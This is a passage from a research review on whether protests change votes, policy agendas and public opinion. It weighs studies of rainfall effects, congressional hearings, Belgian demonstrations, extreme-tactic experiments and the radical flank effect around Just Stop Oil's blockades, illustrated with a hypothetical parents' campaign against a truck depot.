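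| Study | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party | 18.81 | 7.85 |
| Women's March | 9.62 | 4.47 |
| **Pooled** | **11.95** | **4.00** |
| Invented study, same size as the Tea Party study | 0 | 7.85 |
| Invented study, same size as the Women's March study | 0 | 4.47 |
| **All four pooled** | **6.43** | **4.01** |

Dickens used a cautious version of the Women's March estimate, 9.62, which is why it is lower than 12.7. This estimate is more certain than the other, 18.81, so it counts for about three-quarters of the average: 0.75 × 9.62 + 0.25 × 18.81 is about 11.9. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in each direction, from about 4 to 20, so zero effect looks very unlikely on these two studies alone.

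Dickens added the two invented studies to test for publication bias, supposing that for each published study, another of the same size had found no effect and gone unpublished. Adding them cuts the average to 6.43, and the confidence interval, now about −1 to 14, includes zero. The average falls by slightly less than half because the method weights studies more equally when their results disagree, which increases the influence of the large Tea Party estimate.

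Nobody knows how many unpublished studies there are. Dickens calls the test deliberately conservative, but it may not be conservative enough, since Gethin and Pons found little effect in 13 of 14 waves, far more than the half that the test assumes. With three invented studies for each real one, the average would fall to roughly 3. Experiments where people read about protests also show some evidence of publication bias. In the collection that Orazani and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, although the gap disappeared once they accounted for the kinds of protest involved.

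The pooled figure also combines two different outcomes, votes for one party and votes for women in both parties. And it can't apply to every marcher. The Women's March drew about 1.2 percent of the population, and multiplying that by 11.95 gives a shift of 14 points, which is implausibly large for a single march. At best, the figure describes the effect of the last few people to decide to come, in places where turnout was low. At the Tea Party study's average turnout of 0.16 percent, it implies a gain of about 1.9 points, or 1.0 after adding the invented studies.

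Dickens still puts the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90 percent, while noting that all the natural experiments concern large, nationwide American protests. That is reasonable if it means that some protests have changed votes, but it doesn't follow that the next protest probably will.

### Why the findings conflict

The rainfall studies measure only local effects. Gethin and Pons looked for both local and national effects and found that both were close to zero for most protest waves, so the difference between local and national effects doesn't by itself explain why the findings conflict.

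The choice of movements probably explains more. The rainfall method works only for movements that gather outdoors in many places on the same day, and researchers usually apply it to movements that are already famous. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed Tea Party activists and found that strangers who met at the rallies often set up local groups. The movement then put much of its effort into those groups and into raising money. Gethin and Pons describe recent movements as spontaneous, coordinated through social media and without stable leadership. If rallies change votes mainly by starting organizations, these movements should have less effect, though one conservative movement from 2009 is limited evidence for this.

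The evidence on the Women's March is mixed, because Gethin and Pons also studied it and found no consistent effect on attitudes or political behaviour. Both results could be right. Someone who voted for a Democratic man in 2016 and a Democratic woman in 2018 raises the share of votes going to women but not the Democratic share. Larreboure and González would count that as a change, but a researcher who tracks party votes would not. Alternatively, the march may have had no effect on votes, and the link between votes and the weather may have been a coincidence.

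Studies of opinion can also miss changes in turnout. In the dry counties the Republicans gained votes and the Democrats lost hardly any, which suggests that the Tea Party rallies mostly brought out people who would not otherwise have voted. These people may have already agreed with the movement, in which case a survey about taxes would show no change. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gethin and Pons also asked about plans to vote and found no effect outside the 2020 protests. But people's plans are an imperfect guide to whether they vote.

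Extra turnout helps a movement only if the candidates disagree about its demand. The Tea Party's supporters knew which party would cut taxes and spending. In the town with the truck depot, if both candidates for a council seat oppose the truck rule, a march that brings 200 more parents to the polls won't add a council vote for the rule. The parents would first need to change a candidate's mind or find someone else to run.

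## Which stages of policymaking do protests influence?

Protests can also influence officials between elections, as they decide which problems to discuss, what to say about them and how to vote. Researchers have counted these decisions over many years and compared them with the number and size of protests. They mostly find that protests do more to get an issue discussed than to get a law passed, though even the effect on discussion is often small.

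### Getting an issue onto the agenda

US congressional committees hold public hearings on problems they are considering, so researchers often use hearings to measure official attention. In *Protest and Policymaking* (2007), King, Bentele and Soule compared the number of hearings on various rights issues, such as abortion and the rights of disabled people, with the number of protests about each. Congress held more hearings on an issue when protests about it were frequent enough to stand out from those on competing issues. According to Baumgartner and McCarthy's course outline, *Protest, Social Movements and Public Policy*, the study covered 13 issues, and the researchers considered several rival explanations, including public opinion, news coverage and court cases.

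The researchers compared hearings with protests in the same year, which makes it hard to tell which came first. Suppose a committee holds a hearing on disability rights in March, and campaigners respond with ten rallies in April. The yearly totals would show many protests and an extra hearing, but not that the hearing caused the protests. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* (2012), Walgrave and Vliegenthart describe an earlier study of women's issues by Soule and three colleagues, which used quarterly figures and concluded that hearings led to protests, not the other way round.

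Summaries of the same study can also differ. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites Olzak and Soule as showing that environmental protests increased the number of congressional hearings between 1961 and 1990. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's summary of that study credits the movement's conventional activities instead. The Fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in crediting protests.

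Walgrave and Vliegenthart gathered more detailed data for Belgium. They used newspapers and police archives to list 3,839 demonstrations between 1993 and 2000, with about four million participants. They sorted the demonstrations, news stories, questions in parliament, government decisions and laws into 25 issues, such as education and the environment. They could then check, for example, whether the government made more decisions about the environment in the week after a demonstration about it. They adjusted for how much attention the issue was already getting, for news coverage and for the parties' election manifestos.

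| Outcome | One more demonstration | 1,000 more people at the average demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper front pages, next day | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Television news, same day | No clear effect | +1.3% |
| Questions in parliament, next week | No clear effect overall | No clear effect |
| Government decisions, next week | +0.7% | No clear effect |
| Laws, following months | No clear effect | +0.9% |

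These effects are tiny. The government made about two decisions on the average issue every three weeks, so a 0.7 percent increase amounts to roughly one extra decision for every 215 demonstrations.

Each demonstration about the environment, transport, peace, development aid or nuclear energy raised government attention by about 16 percent more than a demonstration on another issue did. For the environment, this implies one extra decision for about every 15 demonstrations, or perhaps ten of the hundred or so environmental decisions in those eight years. The researchers think these demonstrations had a larger effect because the movements behind them were outsiders that relied on protest to be heard. Belgian trade unions and other established groups already sat on official advisory bodies.

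The effect on laws is the least certain. The estimate implies that if the average demonstration on an issue grew by 10,000 people and stayed that large, about one more law on the issue would pass every two years. But the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. The result would not be statistically significant under the more common two-tailed test.

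Some of the apparent effects could also come from the events that prompted the protests. In the mid-1990s, Belgium had probably the largest wave of protest in its history, after the police and courts made serious mistakes in a search for a child murderer. The government would have had to discuss the justice system even if nobody had marched. The adjustments for news coverage and earlier attention should remove much of this problem, but probably not all.

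Walgrave and Vliegenthart counted every decision or law on an issue, whichever side it favoured, so they measured attention to the issue rather than agreement with the protesters. For example, a new law that made it easier to build motorways would count as a response to a protest against motorways.

### What politicians say and believe

Protests may change what politicians say in public before they change what politicians do. *Does protest influence political speech* (Barrie, Fleming and Rowan, 2023) examines UK climate protests between 2017 and 2019, using about 2.4 million tweets by 553 MPs and about 150,000 records of parliamentary speeches. After protests in their areas, MPs said more about the climate online, but not in parliament.

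The researchers chose this case because they thought an effect was especially likely, so finding none in parliament is fairly strong evidence that local protests don't easily change debates. MPs can tweet at any time but have limited speaking time in parliament. However, comparing areas would miss any effect that national news of the school strikes had on every MP.

Wasow did find that nonviolent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 led members of Congress to talk more about civil rights, particularly when the police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Those protests were national news for years, so the movement's scale may explain the difference from the British result. Schürmann, whose study the Climate Emergency Fund cites, found that German legislators paid more attention to environmental issues when there were more Fridays for Future protests in their districts.

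Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested whether protests change politicians' minds. In 2015 they showed 269 members of Belgium's national and regional parliaments television news items about a demonstration. They varied the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, the four features that Tilly thought movements try to display. One politician might see a large crowd that agreed on its demand, and another a small crowd that disagreed. The politicians then reported how important they thought the issue was, what position they took on it and whether they intended to act.

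The protesters' numbers and unity had the most effect. The politicians moved towards the protesters' position, and became more willing to act, by roughly 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Random assignment rules out the confounders that affect other studies of officials, but the survey experiment measured intentions rather than votes. An increase of less than half a point may disappear by the time of a vote, particularly in Belgium, where party discipline is strong.

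The result for unity fits *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of congressional attention, which argues that a protest with a focused message is more likely to affect policy because lawmakers can tell what the protesters want. Three hundred parents who all ask for a ban on old trucks before 9 a.m. give a councillor something to vote on. If a third of them want the depot closed and another third are there about school meals, she learns mainly that they are unhappy. Movements that avoid specific demands to keep a broad coalition together, as No Kings does, may therefore have more difficulty influencing legislation.

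### Votes in Congress

Several researchers have looked for effects on roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. Petrow's *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*, a study of American protest from 1972 to 1995, describes work by the political scientist Daniel Gillion. Gillion counted protests by racial and ethnic minorities in each congressional district and found that they influenced how the district's representative voted.

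The political scientist LaGina Gause studied votes on civil rights issues in the early 1990s. According to The World's *Legislating peace and security* (2020), Gause found that Congress was more likely to act on an issue when people protested about it than when they only told pollsters that they cared. Protests by poor people and by racial and ethnic minorities had more influence than protests by richer, whiter groups. Gause argues that this is because these groups give up more to protest. A cleaner who loses a day's pay to attend a rally shows her representative that she cares a great deal about the issue, possibly enough for it to decide her vote.

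This is a good explanation, but a representative who already cares about poor constituents might both attract their protests and vote for their demands. The rainfall study by Madestam and colleagues avoids this problem. It found that members from districts where the day of the protests was dry voted slightly more conservatively, which makes it more credible that protest can influence Congress, at least for one movement.

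### From a hearing to a law

The evidence is weaker for laws than for hearings. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006), in *Where and How Do Movements Matter*, found that the American environmental movement increased the number of environmental hearings between 1961 and 1990, but found no evidence that its activities directly affected the number of environmental laws. Congress passed more environmental laws when the issue was prominent on its agenda, so the movement could have influenced laws indirectly.

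Soule and Brayden King argue that movements lose influence at later stages because the rules are stricter and the stakes are higher, and the suffrage study that King co-wrote gives the same explanation. A committee chair can usually schedule a hearing without the whole chamber's approval, but a law needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so opponents have more chances to stop it.

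The effect of protest shrinks at later stages partly because only some hearings lead to rules. If, for example, marches raise the chance of a council hearing on truck rules from 40 to 60 percent, and one hearing in five leads to a rule, the chance of a rule rises from 8 to 12 percent. A researcher who compared 100 towns that had marches with 100 that didn't would usually find that the 20-point difference in hearings was statistically significant but the 4-point difference in rules was not, even though the marches had increased the number of rules by half.

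*Useless Protest?* (Marco Giugni, 2007) examines policy on the issues raised by the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1977 and 1995. Petrow lists it among the field's prominent null results. Three movements over 19 years provide limited data, so the null result is stronger evidence against a large, regular effect on policy than against a small or occasional one.

Protests may also help pass laws when combined with other tactics. Johnson and colleagues found that Congress was more likely to pass environmental laws when protest and conventional tactics were both common. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*, an article on a study of environmental hearings, suggests this is because protests draw attention to issues that legislators have overlooked, while experts who testify help them choose measures that will work. The parents' march might persuade the council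 to consider a truck rule, but the council would still need someone to explain which engines the rule should cover.

Protests can influence later stages of policymaking more than early ones. In Belgium, they affected government decisions more than questions in parliament, even though asking a question commits nobody to anything. The Belgian government proposes nearly all the laws that pass, and the parties in government usually vote together, so demonstrators have good reason to target ministers, who can act on their demands. American studies have mostly examined a system in which committees and individual legislators have much more power.

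### Protest and sympathetic officials

In Amenta and his colleagues' political mediation model, protest influences policy through officials who see the movement as helping or threatening their own goals, the most important of which is usually re-election. An official who sympathizes with a movement can win new supporters, or make existing ones more enthusiastic, by taking up its cause. An official whose voters dislike the movement has much less reason to help. Whether a march succeeds can therefore depend on who is in government.

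In the town with the truck depot, the parents reach the council through the three councillors who favour the rule. The march gives these councillors a reason to ask for a hearing and evidence to show their undecided colleagues. If no councillor favoured the rule, the march might be just as large, but nobody on the council would propose anything. Leuschner (2024) similarly argues that policy change becomes more likely if politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their own parties.

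Sympathetic governments might pass more of the laws a movement wants even without protest, so researchers test the model by looking for an interaction, meaning that protest has a larger effect when more officials are sympathetic. Soule and King found this kind of pattern for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. State legislators introduced more bills on it where there were more movement organizations, but the effect depended on how strong the Democrats were. Petrow found that liberal protests had more effect on voting in Congress when the Democrats had gained seats, though this result was statistically significant only by a very loose standard.

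The experiment in Belgium partly conflicts with this view. Wouters and Walgrave found little evidence that politicians' existing views changed how strongly they responded to a more impressive protest. But those views could still matter at a later stage. A protest may move a sympathetic and a hostile politician by the same small amount, yet only the sympathetic one may then be willing to sponsor a bill.

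Johnson and colleagues found that conventional tactics and strong organizations did more to produce hearings when the political climate was favourable, while protest was associated with more laws when it was unfavourable. Supporters of the model had similarly argued that challengers need more assertive tactics when officials are hostile. This makes the model more realistic but harder to disprove, because a protest that works under a hostile government can also count as evidence for it.

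### Does public opinion explain the results?

The sociologist Paul Burstein argues that researchers give movements too much credit for changing policy. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they usually vote with the majority of the public. If most people want cleaner air, some of them will march and Congress will pass laws against pollution, but it might have passed them without the marches. American support for environmental protection rose rapidly in the late 1960s and peaked around the first Earth Day in 1970. Congress passed more than thirty major environmental laws during the 1970s. This timing fits Burstein's argument as well as it fits the claim that the movement brought about the laws.

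Burstein's argument predicts that movement organizations will look less influential in studies that take public opinion into account. According to Johnson and colleagues, Burstein and April Linton tested this by combining the results of earlier studies. They confirmed that public opinion is important but found no evidence for the prediction about organizations. This is a point in the movements' favour, although studies of whether organizations influence policy have had very mixed results.

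According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, Jon Agnone compared the effects of public opinion, protest and conventional advocacy on federal environmental laws between 1960 and 1998, using data from the New York Times. His study suggests that protest amplifies public opinion, because legislators are more likely to act on what the public wants when people are also protesting about it. This is the signalling route, and it depends on the public already agreeing with the protesters. If only 20 percent of the town favoured the truck rule, a march would mostly reveal how few supporters the parents had.

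This explanation fits Gethin and Pons's finding that polls stayed flat after most waves of protest, but the evidence for it is not conclusive. Agnone also worked on the study that covered most of the same years and found no direct effect of protest on environmental laws. The conclusion seems to depend on which years, activities and laws the researchers count.

Protest could also influence policy by changing public opinion. Adjusting for opinion would then hide the effect of protest, much as adjusting for the number of participants hid part of the effect of nonviolence. For example, Costain and Majstorovic found that the American women's movement influenced the number of bills Congress passed only through public opinion, so a study that compared years with equal public support would have found no effect.

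Petrow looked for this indirect route across all liberal causes except abortion. He compared the total number of participants in liberal protests in Washington, D.C., in each quarter from 1972 to 1995 with voting in Congress and with "policy mood", a 100-point measure of how much the public wants the government to do. By his estimates, a million protesters moved policy mood about 4 points in a liberal direction and voting in each chamber about 2 points. He found no significant direct effect on the laws Congress passed, but estimated that the changes in mood and Senate voting made those laws about 1 point more liberal.

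There are several reasons to doubt these estimates. In most quarters there was little or no liberal protest in Washington, so the results depend heavily on a few very large marches. The largest total, about 1.6 million people in spring 1993, came just after a Democratic president took office, so estimating the protests' effect requires separating it from the new president's. When Petrow counted protests instead of protesters, he found no significant effect. In one model, conservative protests also seemed to make the public more liberal. A backlash could explain this, but so could some outside influence that produced protests on both sides.

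Petrow's estimates also imply that the 2017 Women's March in Washington moved policy mood by about 2 points. Gethin and Pons, who used much more frequent data, found no consistent change. Protests may therefore influence law indirectly by changing public opinion, but Petrow has probably overestimated the size of this effect.

### Police policy after 2020

Officials who take up a movement's issue can move policy in several directions at once, as they did after the 2020 protests. Many protesters wanted cities to move money from the police to other services. In June 2020, nine of the 13 members of the Minneapolis city council pledged to dismantle the police department. That December the council moved about $8 million, less than 5 percent, out of a proposed police budget of $179 million. In November 2021, about 56 percent of voters rejected a proposal to replace the department.

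In August 2020 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to remove about a third of the police budget, mostly by moving services such as forensics to other departments over time. In 2021 the state legislature responded with a law that penalized large cities for cutting police spending, and Austin restored the money. The protesters had won over the city council, but the less sympathetic legislature could overrule it.

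Rules on police conduct changed more lastingly in some places. Within a month of Floyd's death, Colorado banned chokeholds, required most officers to wear body cameras and made it easier to sue individual officers. The U.S. House passed a police reform bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did. This fits the pattern in which a movement gains attention and even a vote in one chamber but no law, and it fits Gethin and Pons's finding that the protests over Floyd's death, unlike most others, increased legislative activity on racial issues.

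It is much harder to say whether the protests changed police behavior. The Washington Post recorded about a thousand fatal police shootings in the United States in 2019 and somewhat more in each of the next four years. This doesn't show that the new rules failed, because most of the country didn't adopt rules like Colorado's, and homicides rose by nearly 30 percent in 2020. That rise probably also made voters and politicians less willing to cut police budgets. A researcher would need to compare shootings in places that changed their rules with those in similar places that didn't, and check whether officers followed the new rules.

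## How does the public react to blockades and property damage?

Many of the protests that researchers have compared with hearings, laws and votes in Congress were marches or rallies. Protesters who think officials are ignoring their marches sometimes block a road or damage property. Most people dislike these tactics, but they may still like the rest of the movement or agree with its demand. A driver stuck behind the blockade at the depot gate could be furious with the parents sitting there but still like the parents' association that is negotiating with the council and support the truck rule. Researchers have asked about all three opinions, and the answers often differ.

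### Six experiments on extreme protest

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were randomly assigned to read about more moderate or more extreme protesters, then said how much they supported the movement behind the protest. The extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalizing property. The movements included animal rights groups, opponents of Donald Trump, opponents of abortion and protesters against police violence towards Black people. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology website.

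In each of six experiments, people supported a movement less if it used more extreme tactics. In five, their negative reactions also led them to support the movement's central cause less. These effects were largely the same whatever people's ideology or previous views on the issue. In *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*, a University of Toronto summary, Feinberg adds that even a movement's natural sympathizers became less supportive.

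The researchers explain the loss of support through identification, meaning how much people feel the protesters are like them. In three of the experiments, they tested a longer sequence. For example, a resident who reads that parents trapped drivers for an hour might think this was wrong, feel less emotionally connected to the parents, identify with them less, and so support them less. The answers fit this sequence, but the researchers measured these feelings rather than assigning them at random, so some people may instead have said they felt unlike the protesters because they already didn't support them.

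The definition of "extreme" also limits what the experiments show. Feinberg and colleagues counted an action as extreme if people perceived it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, so the definition already includes part of the negative reaction. A blockade that most people thought harmless might not count. They accept that the public probably sees some extreme actions as justified, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020).

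### Does disliking the protesters reduce support for their demand?

*Just Stop Oil*, a 2022 article in The Conversation, describes other experiments, which suggest that people can support protesters less without supporting their demands any less. The researchers had repeated the result with British, American and Polish participants and with protests about racial justice, abortion rights and climate change. They had not yet published these repeats, so other researchers couldn't check them.

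Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments that Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues ran on climate protest. The first involved 178 Australian psychology students, and the second involved 511 people in the UK, chosen to match the country politically. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. The building was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop or shopping centre open to the public.

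In both experiments, people saw the disruptive activists as more immoral, identified with them less and supported their group less. In the British experiment, which included more detailed questions, people who had read about the extreme protest were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than those who had read about the rally. Their support for the wider climate movement was no lower.

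Nylund suggests that people may distinguish more clearly between activists and their cause when the cause is as well known as climate change. This is plausible, because someone who has heard about climate change for twenty years has less reason to judge it by how activists on the news behave. Residents who first learn about diesel fumes from a blockade might be more likely to judge the truck rule by the blockade.

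The findings may also conflict less than they seem to. Feinberg and colleagues describe people supporting a cause less because they dislike the protesters. The same story could also remind readers that the issue is serious, and the two effects could cancel out. An experiment that measured only overall support would then find no change.

### The activist's dilemma

The activist's dilemma is the claim that extreme protest raises awareness of a movement and puts pressure on institutions but tends to lower popular support for the movement. Feinberg and colleagues tested only the effect on support and relied on earlier research for the other effects.

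Many activists may not see a dilemma. In an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, activists said they were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win popular support. Others don't need popularity to recruit, since only a small share of people ever become activists. A group that wants 300 new members could gain from an action that annoys thousands. The researchers suggest that a little-known movement might begin with more extreme action and become moderate later, though their experiments did not test this sequence.

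In his critique *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Özden accepts that an extreme protest does less for support than a moderate one per person who hears about it. But he objects that everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, whereas in real life many more people hear about an extreme protest than a moderate one. Özden co-wrote the Social Change Lab review of protest research and has publicly defended radical tactics.

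Suppose 2,000 residents hear about the parents' march and support for the truck rule rises by five percentage points among them, adding 100 supporters. The blockade gets on regional television, so 20,000 residents hear about it. Two outcomes are possible.

| | Residents who hear about it | Change in support among them | Supporters gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2,000 | +5 points | +100 |
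| Blockade, if the news helps | 20,000 | +1 point | +200 |
| Blockade, if the news hurts | 20,000 | −1 point | −200 |

In both cases, an experiment comparing the two stories would find that the blockade did worse than the march. But in the first case the blockade wins over twice as many people as the march, and in the second its extra coverage reduces support further. Özden's objection therefore holds only if news of a blockade is better for the movement than no news. Testing that requires a group of participants who read about no protest. Nylund and his colleagues compared extreme protests only with moderate ones, so their results don't show whether the objection holds.

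### What the coverage contains

Özden is clearly right about the amount of coverage. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held "the Big One", a march in London with hundreds of times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Berglund and colleagues counted mentions in British newspapers and found that Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month. Extinction Rebellion's coverage peaked in April 2019, before it moved away from disruption, at more than 4,000 mentions in a month.

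The coverage also differed from the descriptions that people read in experiments. The most common subject label on articles about Just Stop Oil was civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. About 14 percent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of the group's demand. Even in the Guardian, which was fairly balanced, the number of articles about the group that clearly stated the demand fell from 19 of 27 in April 2022 to two of 34 in June 2023. In a sample from the whole press, the share of articles that quoted activists roughly halved between the same two months.

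Experiments therefore hold constant both the amount of coverage and its tone. Özden's objection to fixing the amount suggests that experiments underestimate what disruption achieves. But fixing the tone may make the results too favourable to disruption, because a participant who reads a short, neutral account of a blockade may react better than someone who reads that "eco-zealots" have ruined a tennis match.

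In July 2023, when Just Stop Oil interrupted Wimbledon and other sporting events, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157 from 2021 to 2024. Much of this coverage attacked the protesters, but it reached people who may read little else about the climate.

German newspapers treated road blockades in a similar way. Hendrik Meyer and his colleagues compared coverage of Fridays for Future with coverage of the Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, reporters usually connected Fridays for Future with its demands, but all kinds of outlets covered the Last Generation mainly as a matter of extremism and crime.

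Meyer thinks the Last Generation's actions had rather negative results in Germany, possibly because blocking cars offends Germans as deeply as violence offends people elsewhere. This is his interpretation, since he measured news coverage, not public opinion. Hostile coverage may damage a group's reputation without making people care less about the issue, since Germans became more concerned about climate change after both civil disobedience and school strikes.

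### Two predictions about radical flanks

A blockade can also change how people see groups that took no part in it. Predictions differ on how a radical flank affects the moderates in the same movement. The positive prediction is that the flank makes the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Once some parents have blocked the depot gate, a petition from the parents' association seems mild. The negative prediction is that the flank gives the whole movement a bad name, and residents start to think of the association as the people who block roads.

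The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", found evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He studied donations to seven American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970, and found that white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP as more radical ones became active. The radical organizations included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was nonviolent.

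Donation records can't easily show whether radical tactics increase donations to moderates or the reverse. Activists may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already getting money and attention, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. The radicals would then seem to have helped the moderates, although the moderates' success came first.

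### Experiments on radical flanks

Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem with two experiments on a total of 2,772 people. Each participant read about two invented groups from the same movement. The researchers randomly varied the first group's tactics and, separately, its demands. They described the second group to everyone in the same way, as peaceful.

The first experiment was about animal rights. In the radical version, the first group blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the peaceful version, it held marches and teach-ins. The second experiment was about climate change, and the radicals in it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

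In both experiments, people supported the peaceful second group more if the first group had used radical tactics. They also saw the second group as less radical and identified with it more, as the positive prediction implies. The first group's demands made little difference, such as whether the climate group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year or phase out some uses over 15 years. This evidence suggests that parents who sit down at the gate might make the association look moderate, while a peaceful march for a town without any trucks would do little to change how it looks.

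Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested the same idea before they had seen those results. Participants read invented newspaper articles about two protest groups, which were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. In a British experiment with 485 people, the groups were protesting because a university had reduced the sustainable food at its events, and the violent group harassed people and injured a security guard. In an American experiment with 455 people, the groups opposed fracking, and the violent group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property.

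The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Most were calculated for this report from the published averages and test results.

| Experiment | Moderate group's gain from having a radical flank | Flank's loss from using radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 0.14 | Significant loss |
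| Dasch and colleagues, university food | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 0.16 (not significant) | 1.1 |

Three of the four gains for the moderates are close to 0.15, which is small. In the climate experiment, average support for the peaceful group rose from 69 to 73. The gain in the university experiment was large, perhaps partly because nearly everyone in that sample already held environmentalist views. In the fracking experiment, the gain was significant only among people sympathetic to environmental causes. But the difference between sympathizers and others was not significant, so this is weak evidence that only sympathizers respond.

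The radical flank always lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the fracking experiment, it lost support partly because people compared it with a peaceful group. They rated their support for the violent group at 2.70 out of 7 when the other group was also violent, but at 1.91 when the other group was peaceful.

Neither experiment by Simpson and colleagues found that the radical flank changed support for the movement's wider goals, which were eating less meat in the first experiment and climate policy in the second. Dasch and colleagues measured support mainly as willingness to join a group's protests or give it money, so their results offer little evidence about support for policy. The moderates became a bit more popular, but there is no sign that the public moved closer to their demands.

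The design of these experiments probably biases the results toward the positive prediction. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. The groups also had separate names, and nobody tried to present them as one group. In a real dispute, the depot owner would have good reason to tell the newspaper that the association and the blockaders were the same people. Similarly, a Conservative minister in Britain called the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil.

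A review of the field by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) found, according to the University of Hamburg's summary, that radical flanks have often helped moderates, but that a negative effect seems more likely when the flank is violent. In these experiments, the flanks injured a guard or threw stones, yet the moderates still gained or at least didn't lose. The results may differ because participants read newspaper articles, written by researchers, that identified who was violent. People who see a real riot on television may blame everyone who turned up.

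### The M25 blockades

Just Stop Oil had encountered this research through books such as Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, according to Waging Nonviolence (2023), which interviewed 12 of its members. From November 7 to 11, 2022, members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic.

Social Change Lab knew the dates of the blockades in advance, so it commissioned a YouGov survey before they began. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on November 4 and 1,415 of them again after the campaign. The researchers wanted to know whether the blockades changed people's views of Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate environmental organization.

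Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent of the public, an increase of about 1.75 million people. But coverage of the COP27 climate summit, held at the same time, may have caused some or all of the increase. The researchers therefore also compared people within the sample and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil during the fortnight also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

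The size of this link suggests that the blockades explain only part of the increase in support for Friends of the Earth. Support was 0.09 points higher for each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the blockades would account for about 0.21 × 0.09 = 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support. That would be about a third of the increase, or less than one percentage point of the public.

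Even this share is uncertain, because people who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit. The researchers reply that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which news about the summit should also have raised. That makes the summit a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other effects of following the news. The survey also asked about both organizations together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them, as in the experiments.

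Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, but it did not rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The link between the two increases was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The policy questions, listed in *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, included whether the government should stop granting new oil and gas licences. The blockades may therefore have helped a moderate organization slightly without winning support for the blockaders' own demand. Simpson and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

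The average could also hide opposite shifts in opinion. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who identified weakly with Friends of the Earth seemed to become less supportive of climate policies, while those who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth seemed to become more supportive. The difference was not significant in a test of changes between the two surveys. If the difference were real, politicians who depend on sceptical voters would have more reason to oppose climate policies.

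Social Change Lab had also surveyed the public around Just Stop Oil's blockades of oil depots in April 2022 and found no negative effect on support for climate policies. The researchers speculate that people were more tolerant because the protesters targeted the oil industry and caused less trouble for drivers. But in Nylund's experiments, people judged activists no more favorably for targeting a fossil fuel company than for targeting a shop, though his participants only read about the protests and were not inconvenienced by them.

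### Property damage

Few studies isolate the effect of damaging property, because researchers often combine it with other tactics. The extreme protesters in Nylund's study blockaded a building and spray-painted it. The radicals in the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues damaged company property and also threw stones at employees' cars. We therefore can't infer from a fall in support for these groups how people would react to property damage alone, such as slashing the tyres of an empty truck at night.

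A George Mason University study found that people considered marches and sit-ins more acceptable than road blockades or damage to works of art, according to Poland Insight's *Radical Climate Protest Tactics May Reduce Public Support for Climate Action*. Dasch and colleagues cite research by Farrer and Klein (2022), who found that the Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. Saboteurs don't choose their targets at random, so some of these places may already have been hostile to the Greens. Still, the result, like most of the evidence, suggests that sabotage is unlikely to make a movement more popular.

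How people react also depends on who they think is responsible. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29 percent of the British public favoured prison for nonviolent disruptive protest such as blocking a road, and 39 percent favoured a minor punishment or none. The question did not mention Just Stop Oil. In a different survey in 2024, a majority approved of the sentences that courts had given the group's members, although some were four or five years long. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the group's unpopularity.

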